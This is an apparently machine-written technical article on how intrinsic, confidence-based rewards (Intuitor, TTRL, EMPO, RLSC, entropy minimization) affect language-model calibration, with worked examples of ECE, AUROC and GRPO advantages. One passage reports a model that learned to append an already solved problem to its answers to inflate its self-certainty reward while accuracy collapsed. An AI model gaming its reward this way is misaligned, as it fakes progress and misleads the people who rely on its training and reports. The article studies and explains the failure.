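# Calibration drift in language models trained with intrinsic rewards and no ground truth

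## Calibration and how it is measured in language models

Calibration is the match between how confident a language model is in its answers and how often those answers are correct. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level, but if only fifty are right, it is overconfident. Good calibration helps people who rely on a model decide which answers to check.

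Calibration drift is the change during training in the gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy. It is a particular worry for training methods that don't use ground truth, meaning correct answers supplied from outside the model. These methods instead compute an intrinsic reward only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. A model trained this way may become more accurate, more confident, or both.

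### From token probabilities to rewarded answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution, and a lower one sharpens it. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so low entropy means a near-certain choice. To write an answer, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

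A language model's probabilities first form in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how pretraining is usually followed by fine-tuning, which aims to improve factuality and behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters and so changes the same probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers supplied by developers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the sum of $-\log p(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$ over the tokens $y_i$ of each supplied answer to a question $q$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the expected value of this kind of loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Imitation therefore pulls a model towards calibration, at least on text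 like its training data.

Reinforcement learning has no such pull toward calibration. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, even if that answer is uncertain. In labelled reinforcement learning, which papers call RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an answer scores 1 if it matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that a lucky guess gets the same reward under this rule as a confident correct answer.

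A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

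Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt matters. If the model samples eight answers, of which six earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The answers that earned 1 then get an advantage of about +0.58, and the others get about −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

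GRPO limits how far each step moves the model in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it, and it adds a KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. In the original run, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question with $\beta = 0.04$, and its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A second, learned model supplied the rewards in that run. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the now familiar variant in which a program checks each answer and returns 0 or 1. Some researchers, including Damani and colleagues, drop the KL penalty. Since GRPO needs only a number for each answer, a score of the model's own confidence can easily replace the check against ground truth.

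### Three ways to read confidence

The word "confidence" covers several quantities, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

One measure of a model's confidence comes from its token probabilities. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. A longer answer has many tokens, and the product of their probabilities shrinks with length, so researchers average the token probabilities instead. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, while Damani and colleagues use the arithmetic mean.

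Confidence can also be measured by agreement among samples. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 50 times at temperature 1 and group the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. Accuracy is measured on that most common answer, which may be right far more often than a single sample.

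The model can also state its confidence as a number, which papers call verbalized confidence. Kim and Kang ask the model for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model produces this number in the same way as any other text, and it need not match the model's underlying token probabilities.

Some methods combine these approaches. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the "True" option. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a decimal number and then averages over the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The same paper uses "self-consistency" for the mean stated confidence among answers in the majority group, whereas elsewhere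 the term usually refers to the size of that group.

### Scoring the match

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows: among all answers with confidence $p$, the share that is correct equals $p$, for every $p$ between 0 and 1. No finite test set has enough answers at each exact value to check this. The standard workaround is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap in each:

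$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that is correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

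$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: on average, no confidence beats the true probability of being correct.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model can be very overconfident and still have a high AUROC.

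A small example shows that ECE and AUROC measure different things. Of 100 answers, 50 have confidence 0.9, and 40 of those are right. The other 50 have confidence 0.6, and 30 of those are right. The first group is 10 points overconfident and the second is exactly calibrated, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 pairs and ties in 1,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

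If every answer instead has confidence 0.99 and the same 70 are right, ECE rises to 0.29. AUROC falls to 0.5 because identical confidences cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Accuracy stays at 70%. The table adds three more variations on the same 100 answers.

| Confidence | Right answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half, 0.6 for half | 70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
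| 0.99 for all | 70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for all | 75 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.95 for half | 70 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.279 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 for all | 70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

With 75 right answers and uniform 0.99 confidence, the model is more accurate than at the start but much worse calibrated. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show this as an improvement. With confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, the ranking is preserved and only the scale is wrong. In the bottom row, ECE is perfect, but the confidence gives no information about which answers to doubt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the two-option version, in which a system that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

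ECE also differs from the gap between mean confidence and accuracy that is used to measure calibration drift. Because the gap compares overall averages, overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others. If a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and 50 at confidence 0.5, and 70% of each group is correct, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. The gap is then zero, but ECE is 0.20. The two measures are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin, as in the second row of the table.

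Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. Guo and colleagues divide a trained model's logits by a single number $T$, which they fit on held-out questions with known answers. The highest logit stays highest, so the chosen answer and the accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. In the 100-answer example, if each question has two options, a temperature of about 4 turns 0.99 and 0.95 into roughly 0.76 and 0.68, and ECE drops from 0.27 to about 0.06. For the model with 0.99 everywhere, a temperature of about 5.4 lowers every confidence to 0.70. ECE is then zero, but AUROC remains 0.5 because the confidences are still identical.

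The method has two limits for language models. First, fitting $T$ requires some ground truth, which training with intrinsic rewards is meant to avoid. Second, the method is guaranteed to preserve accuracy only when the model makes a single choice among fixed options. Raising the temperature while a model samples a long chain of reasoning changes what it writes, and possibly the answer it reaches.

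### When the readings disagree

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They used a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% right. They measured its confidence in those answers using both the confidence it stated and its token probabilities. ECE was nearly the same for both, at 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.36 for token probabilities. But AUROC was 0.72 for token probabilities and 0.50, no better than chance, for stated confidence, so only the token probabilities helped identify which answers were wrong.

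Stated confidence and token probability can differ in level as much as in ranking. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam on which the models scored between 16% and 29%. Mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above mean token probability for the same questions. On easier benchmarks, the two measures mostly differed little in ECE, and neither was consistently lower. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence that is already near its maximum can hardly rise further, so it could hide a drift that token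 probabilities would reveal.

Agreement among samples can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared each answer to 100 trivia questions with three further samples. All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other model's eight. In both models, stated confidence ranked the answers better than agreement did, the opposite of what Damani's result for stated numbers might suggest. These rankings are rough because each model made so few errors, but the unanimous mistakes still matter for any method that treats agreement as a sign of truth.

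Calibration measured from an answer's token probability depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its label fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four datasets, the mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 settings, the change of context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked answers better.

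ECE can be computed in several ways. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe a version with squared gaps. Kim and Kang found that switching the estimator moved the difference between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 for the change of context. The choice of which probability to bin matters more than the estimator. For multiple-choice questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the raw probability of the chosen letter with its share of the probability on all valid letters. ECE differed by 0.149 on average between the two. In one case, the same model on the same questions had an ECE of 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the share.

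Comparing ECE values from different papers is therefore unreliable. It is safer to compare a model's ECE before and after training, provided the prompt, the method of measuring confidence and the binning stay the same.

### What researchers knew before 2025

Early work studied image classifiers more than language. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks had become overconfident and that miscalibration could worsen even as classification error fell. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used temperature scaling as a baseline partly because differences in overall confidence between models can hide other trends.

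Pretrained language models were better calibrated than that record suggested. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. Question format also had a large effect, and replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

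The same team briefly examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers shape the reward. These models appeared badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. This suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the probabilities and left much of their order intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

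Results from 2023 were mixed. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at similar confidence were correct 55% of the time. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated numbers could replace the probabilities that RLHF had distorted. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, ECE was 0.140 when they estimated probability from ten samples and 0.068 when the model stated a number. For GPT-4, ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. Stated numbers did not always help. Claude 1 did worse with a single stated number on science questions, and GPT-4's ECE was still 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. These were large commercial models, and the small open models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested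 later were far less well calibrated on hard questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues later explained this older pattern and tested it more broadly. They argue that if a pretrained model were, for example, 70% confident but only 60% accurate on some recognisable class of questions, lowering the probability of its most likely answer to those questions would reduce its loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. In more than 650 evaluations that measured confidence by agreement among samples, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even those below a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Within one family based on Mistral-7B, the supervised fine-tuned version stayed fairly well calibrated, but a further version trained on preference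 comparisons did not.

Step-by-step reasoning violates the condition because the model cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. On mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a weak plurality of samples. Training that raises agreement among such a model's samples would at first bring confidence closer to accuracy, and would cause overconfidence only if it continued past the point where the two matched.

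## How a model's own confidence becomes a training reward

In 2025 several research groups began to train language models by rewarding the models' own confidence or the agreement among their samples. They did so mainly because ground truth is expensive, whereas an intrinsic reward needs only the questions. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) points out that labelled reinforcement learning needs expert solutions for mathematics and, for programming, test suites and an environment to run the code. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) adds that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in a field.

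### The shared assumption

All these methods assume that a model is more likely to be right when it is more confident. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, limit this assumption to models that are already reasonably capable at the task.

The assumption concerns discrimination, not calibration, so even a very overconfident model can satisfy it. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so confidence only needs to discriminate among those. Zhao and colleagues motivate their reward partly by observing that models are less confident on difficult problems, but that is a difference between questions. A model could have high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one, which would give a good AUROC over a whole benchmark, and still be unable to rank seven answers to one question by correctness.

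A model's confidence carries some information about which of its answers to a question is right, but the signal is noisy. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) used their confidence score, self-certainty, to choose among several answers to the same question with little computation. This improved on greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. But on mathematics with clear final answers, it was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of samples, and they warn that a few samples with spuriously high scores can skew the choice.

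### Rewards from token probabilities

In the formulas below, an answer $y$ to a question $q$ has $L$ tokens, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$.

**Self-certainty.** Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. Its reward is the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution $U$, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

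$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

The reward is zero if every token is equally likely at every step, and it has no upper limit. The inner sum weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the reward depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

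**Token entropy.** The entropy at one position is

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

and the reward is its negative, so near-certain choices score highest. Agarwal and colleagues sum the negative entropy over all tokens in their method, EM-RL. RENT, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced, averages it instead. With a sum, every additional uncertain token lowers the score, which favours short answers. An average removes that pressure, but a model can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict.

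**Sequence probability.** A second version of EM-RL rewards the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r(y) = \log p(y \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t(y_t)$$

An answer's log-probability, averaged over many samples, equals the negative of the summed token entropy. The two can differ for a single answer because the log-probability counts only the tokens the model sampled.

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use the probability itself in a method called RLSC. They started from majority voting and asked what it optimises. Their answer is the chance that two independent samples are identical:

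$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid q)^2$$

The sum of the squared answer probabilities, $\sum_y p(y \mid q)^2$, is largest when all the probability is on one answer. Its gradient weights each sampled answer in proportion to the probability the model already gave it. This gives the loss $-p_{\text{old}}(y \mid q)\log p(y \mid q)$ for each sampled answer, where $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model.

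In practice, Li and colleagues add a constant $\alpha$, for example 0.1, to the weight $p_{\text{old}}$ to stabilise training. A 300-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so adding 0.1 gives all long answers almost the same weight. It is therefore unclear how much the probability weighting contributed to the gains.

**Gap between the top two tokens.** Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF), the method of van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, looks only at the $M$ tokens of the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it:

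$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\bigl[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\bigr]$$

Here $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at position $t$. A large gap between them means the model had no close alternative. The model writes ten candidate answers per question, one from each of its ten most likely first tokens, and the method ranks them by this gap instead of using the gap directly as the reward. The rankings then serve as preference data, replacing the human judgments used in RLHF. Van Niekerk and colleagues also report better calibration.

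### A four-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model is about to write a one-token answer. Training moves its probabilities from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Self-certainty at the start is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl[\log(4 \times 0.7) + 3\log(4 \times 0.1)\bigr] \approx 0.43$$

and the same calculation gives 2.08 at the end. Entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column of the table shows a different distribution, in which the model hesitates between two tokens and has almost ruled out the others.

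| Measure | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 2.08 | 2.46 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Gap between top two | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Chance that two samples match | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

By every measure, the second column is an improvement on the first, whichever token is correct. If the first token is correct, the chance of a right answer rises from 70% to 97%. If the second token is correct, that chance falls from 10% to 1%, but the reward rises by the same amount.

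Self-certainty is highest in the last column because two tokens there have probabilities very close to zero, even though the model gives its most likely token a much lower probability than in the second column. Entropy, the top-two gap and the chance of a match all show the highest confidence in the second column. So "confidence" means different things in different methods, even when they use the same probabilities.

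### Rewards from agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, compares final answers and ignores token probabilities. The model answers a question many times, a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each response, and the most common one, $a_{\text{maj}}$, becomes the pseudo-label:

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = a_{\text{maj}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

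Training then proceeds as in labelled reinforcement learning, with the pseudo-label in place of the ground truth. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 responses for the vote and train on 32 of them.

Entropy minimized policy optimization (EMPO), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, gives partial credit. It groups the $G$ sampled responses by meaning and rewards each with its group's share:

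$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

$C(y_i)$ is the set of responses that mean the same as $y_i$. For mathematics, simple text rules can group the responses. For free-form questions, a small language model can classify whether two responses are equivalent, so EMPO also works when there is no short final answer to vote on.

Suppose seven responses split four, two and one among three answers. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the four and 0 for the other three, which gives GRPO advantages of about +0.87 and −1.15. Under EMPO, the rewards are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the advantages are about +0.84, −0.84 and −1.67. EMPO therefore penalizes the second most common answer less than majority voting does, and the least common answer more.

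Zhang and colleagues present EMPO as minimising semantic entropy, the entropy of these shares, but the average reward in a group is actually the sum of the squared shares. This is RLSC's objective applied to meanings instead of exact text. Minimising the entropy and maximising the sum both push the model to concentrate on one answer. Because a model could earn the reward by repeating a confident mistake, EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low.

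### One Intuitor update

An Intuitor update follows the GRPO procedure but scores answers by the model's self-certainty. For each update in the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues draw 128 problems from the MATH training set, and the model writes seven answers to each. Each answer gets one score, which takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the necessary probabilities.

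GRPO then turns the scores into advantages within each group. For example, in a smaller group of four answers with self-certainty 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6, the mean is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the fourth answer more probable and the other three less probable, with a KL penalty of 0.005. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. One pass through the 7,500 training problems takes 58 updates.

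Intuitor makes the same update whether the fourth answer is the only right one or the only wrong one. If it is the only right one, labelled reinforcement learning would give it an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, which is close to what Intuitor does. If it is the only wrong one, the labelled advantages are −1.73 and +0.58, so Intuitor moves all four answers in the wrong direction.

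Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, a trivial difference in confidence can affect training as much as a large one. Scores of 2.098, 2.100, 2.100 and 2.106, for example, would produce the same advantages as the scores above. Intuitor also trains on questions that the model cannot answer at all. If all seven answers to a question are wrong, a label-based reward would give each one 0 and the model would learn nothing from them, but their self-certainty scores will almost never be equal, so Intuitor still updates the model.

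The scorer has to change along with the model. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty, the trained model learned to append an already solved problem to its answers, which inflated the score while accuracy collapsed.

### Early results

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, after Zhao and colleagues trained it on MATH. MATH500 consists of 500 test problems from MATH. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict what a given program will output.

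| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Ground truth | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor produced about three quarters of the MATH500 gain that training with correct answers did, and voting produced all of it. After training on mathematics alone, however, the Intuitor model rose from 9.3% to 15.3% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, while the model trained with correct answers did not improve. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Intuitor's reward transfers better because it covers the whole reasoning text and not just the final result.

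Further tests in the Intuitor paper make the code result look less secure. The Intuitor model scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench with no KL penalty and 9.0% with a penalty of 0.0001, both slightly below the untrained model, while its MATH500 score barely changed. Intuitor's advantage on code over training with correct answers also disappeared in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with correct answers, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 30.0% and 29.6%. On MATH500, though, Intuitor matched training with correct answers at 7 billion parameters and slightly beat it at 14 billion. It also came within two points of that training on MATH for two models outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B.

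Zuo and colleagues reported much larger gains for TTRL. For each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of each model on the questions without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The benchmarks included AIME 2024 and AMC, which are US school mathematics competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
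| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Each figure is the percentage of single answers that were correct. Copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark also improved on the others. On MATH-500, the same model scored close to a version trained on the test questions with their correct answers.

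The trained models also outperformed the majority vote that supplied their training labels. On every benchmark tested, a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a majority vote over 64 samples from the original model. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answer every time, it could have matched that vote but not beaten it. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to repeating the vote throughout training, so that the pseudo-labels improve as the model does.

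A model can learn even when most of its pseudo-labels are wrong, because most of its rewards can still be correct. On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answers, which served as pseudo-labels, were correct, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly earned 0.

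That 92% probably overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose that two of ten responses give the same wrong number, one is right, and the other seven each give a different wrong number. The vote picks the repeated wrong number, yet seven of the ten rewards are correct. The two responses that earned 1 have an advantage of +2, and the other eight, including the right one, have −0.5, so the update directly reinforces only the repeated wrong answer.

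The other methods produced similar gains. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four samples per question, and the token-entropy reward raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%. GRPO with correct answers reached 42.1%. They used a validation set to choose when to stop each run, which ordinarily requires some known answers. Li and colleagues raised the same model's MATH500 score from 51.4% to 72.6% by training it with RLSC for only 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024 questions. The first version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reported that EMPO raised the model's average on mathematics from 30.7% to 48.1%, and the version published at NeurIPS reported a rise from 33.7% to 51.6%.

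Some of these improvements have little to do with reasoning. Li and colleagues note that the untrained Qwen model often doesn't work properly when evaluated directly, so any training that makes it finish its answers in the expected form will raise its score. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model only for correct formatting. Averaged over their five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 50.2% to 52.8% with either the format reward or random rewards, and to 57.7% with RENT. About a third of RENT's gain therefore required no information about confidence. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

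The gains also depend on the starting model. With the EM-RL rewards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 40.6% to at most 41.6% on the MATH benchmark, while training with labels brought it to 52.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 66% on a task that asks which statements a particular person would endorse. Agarwal and colleagues attribute both results to the models' confidence not tracking correctness. But TTRL improved the same Llama model by 15 points on MATH-500, so the reward and the training questions may also matter.

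The Qwen results may also be explained by the models having seen the benchmark questions in pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data that excluded benchmark material. About ten training steps on a single unlabelled example still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. One example without an answer can hardly teach a model three subjects, so the gains must come mainly from abilities it already had. This fits the proof by He and colleagues that intrinsic rewards sharpen a model's initial preferences.

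## Why these rewards raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike

No intrinsic reward uses the correct answer. If a model has the same probabilities on two questions, training changes both in the same way, even if the model is right on one and wrong on the other. He et al. derived this change for majority voting and proved that repeating it leads to near-total agreement on one answer. Some of their assumptions fail in ordinary training, but this mostly affects how fast confidence rises and which answer gains it.

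### The majority-vote update

Training with a KL penalty looks for the response probabilities $\pi$ that maximise the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divides by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

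Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Under majority voting, the reward is 1 for responses that end in the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer, and let the current model serve as the reference. A full update, meaning one that goes all the way to $\pi^*$, gives

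$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, however narrow the majority was, so a vote of 33 to 31 multiplies the odds by as much as a vote of 60 to 4. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that voting reduces all the samples to one outcome and discards the uncertainty in them.

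With $\beta = 1$, the majority answer's share rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three full updates. If that answer is wrong and the correct one started at 0.40, the correct answer's share falls to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

He and colleagues also derive the update for other rewards. The table applies three of their formulas to a question with two possible one-token answers, again with $\beta = 1$. Each round starts from the result of the previous one.

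| Reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Log-probability of the response | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Share of the answer (EMPO) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

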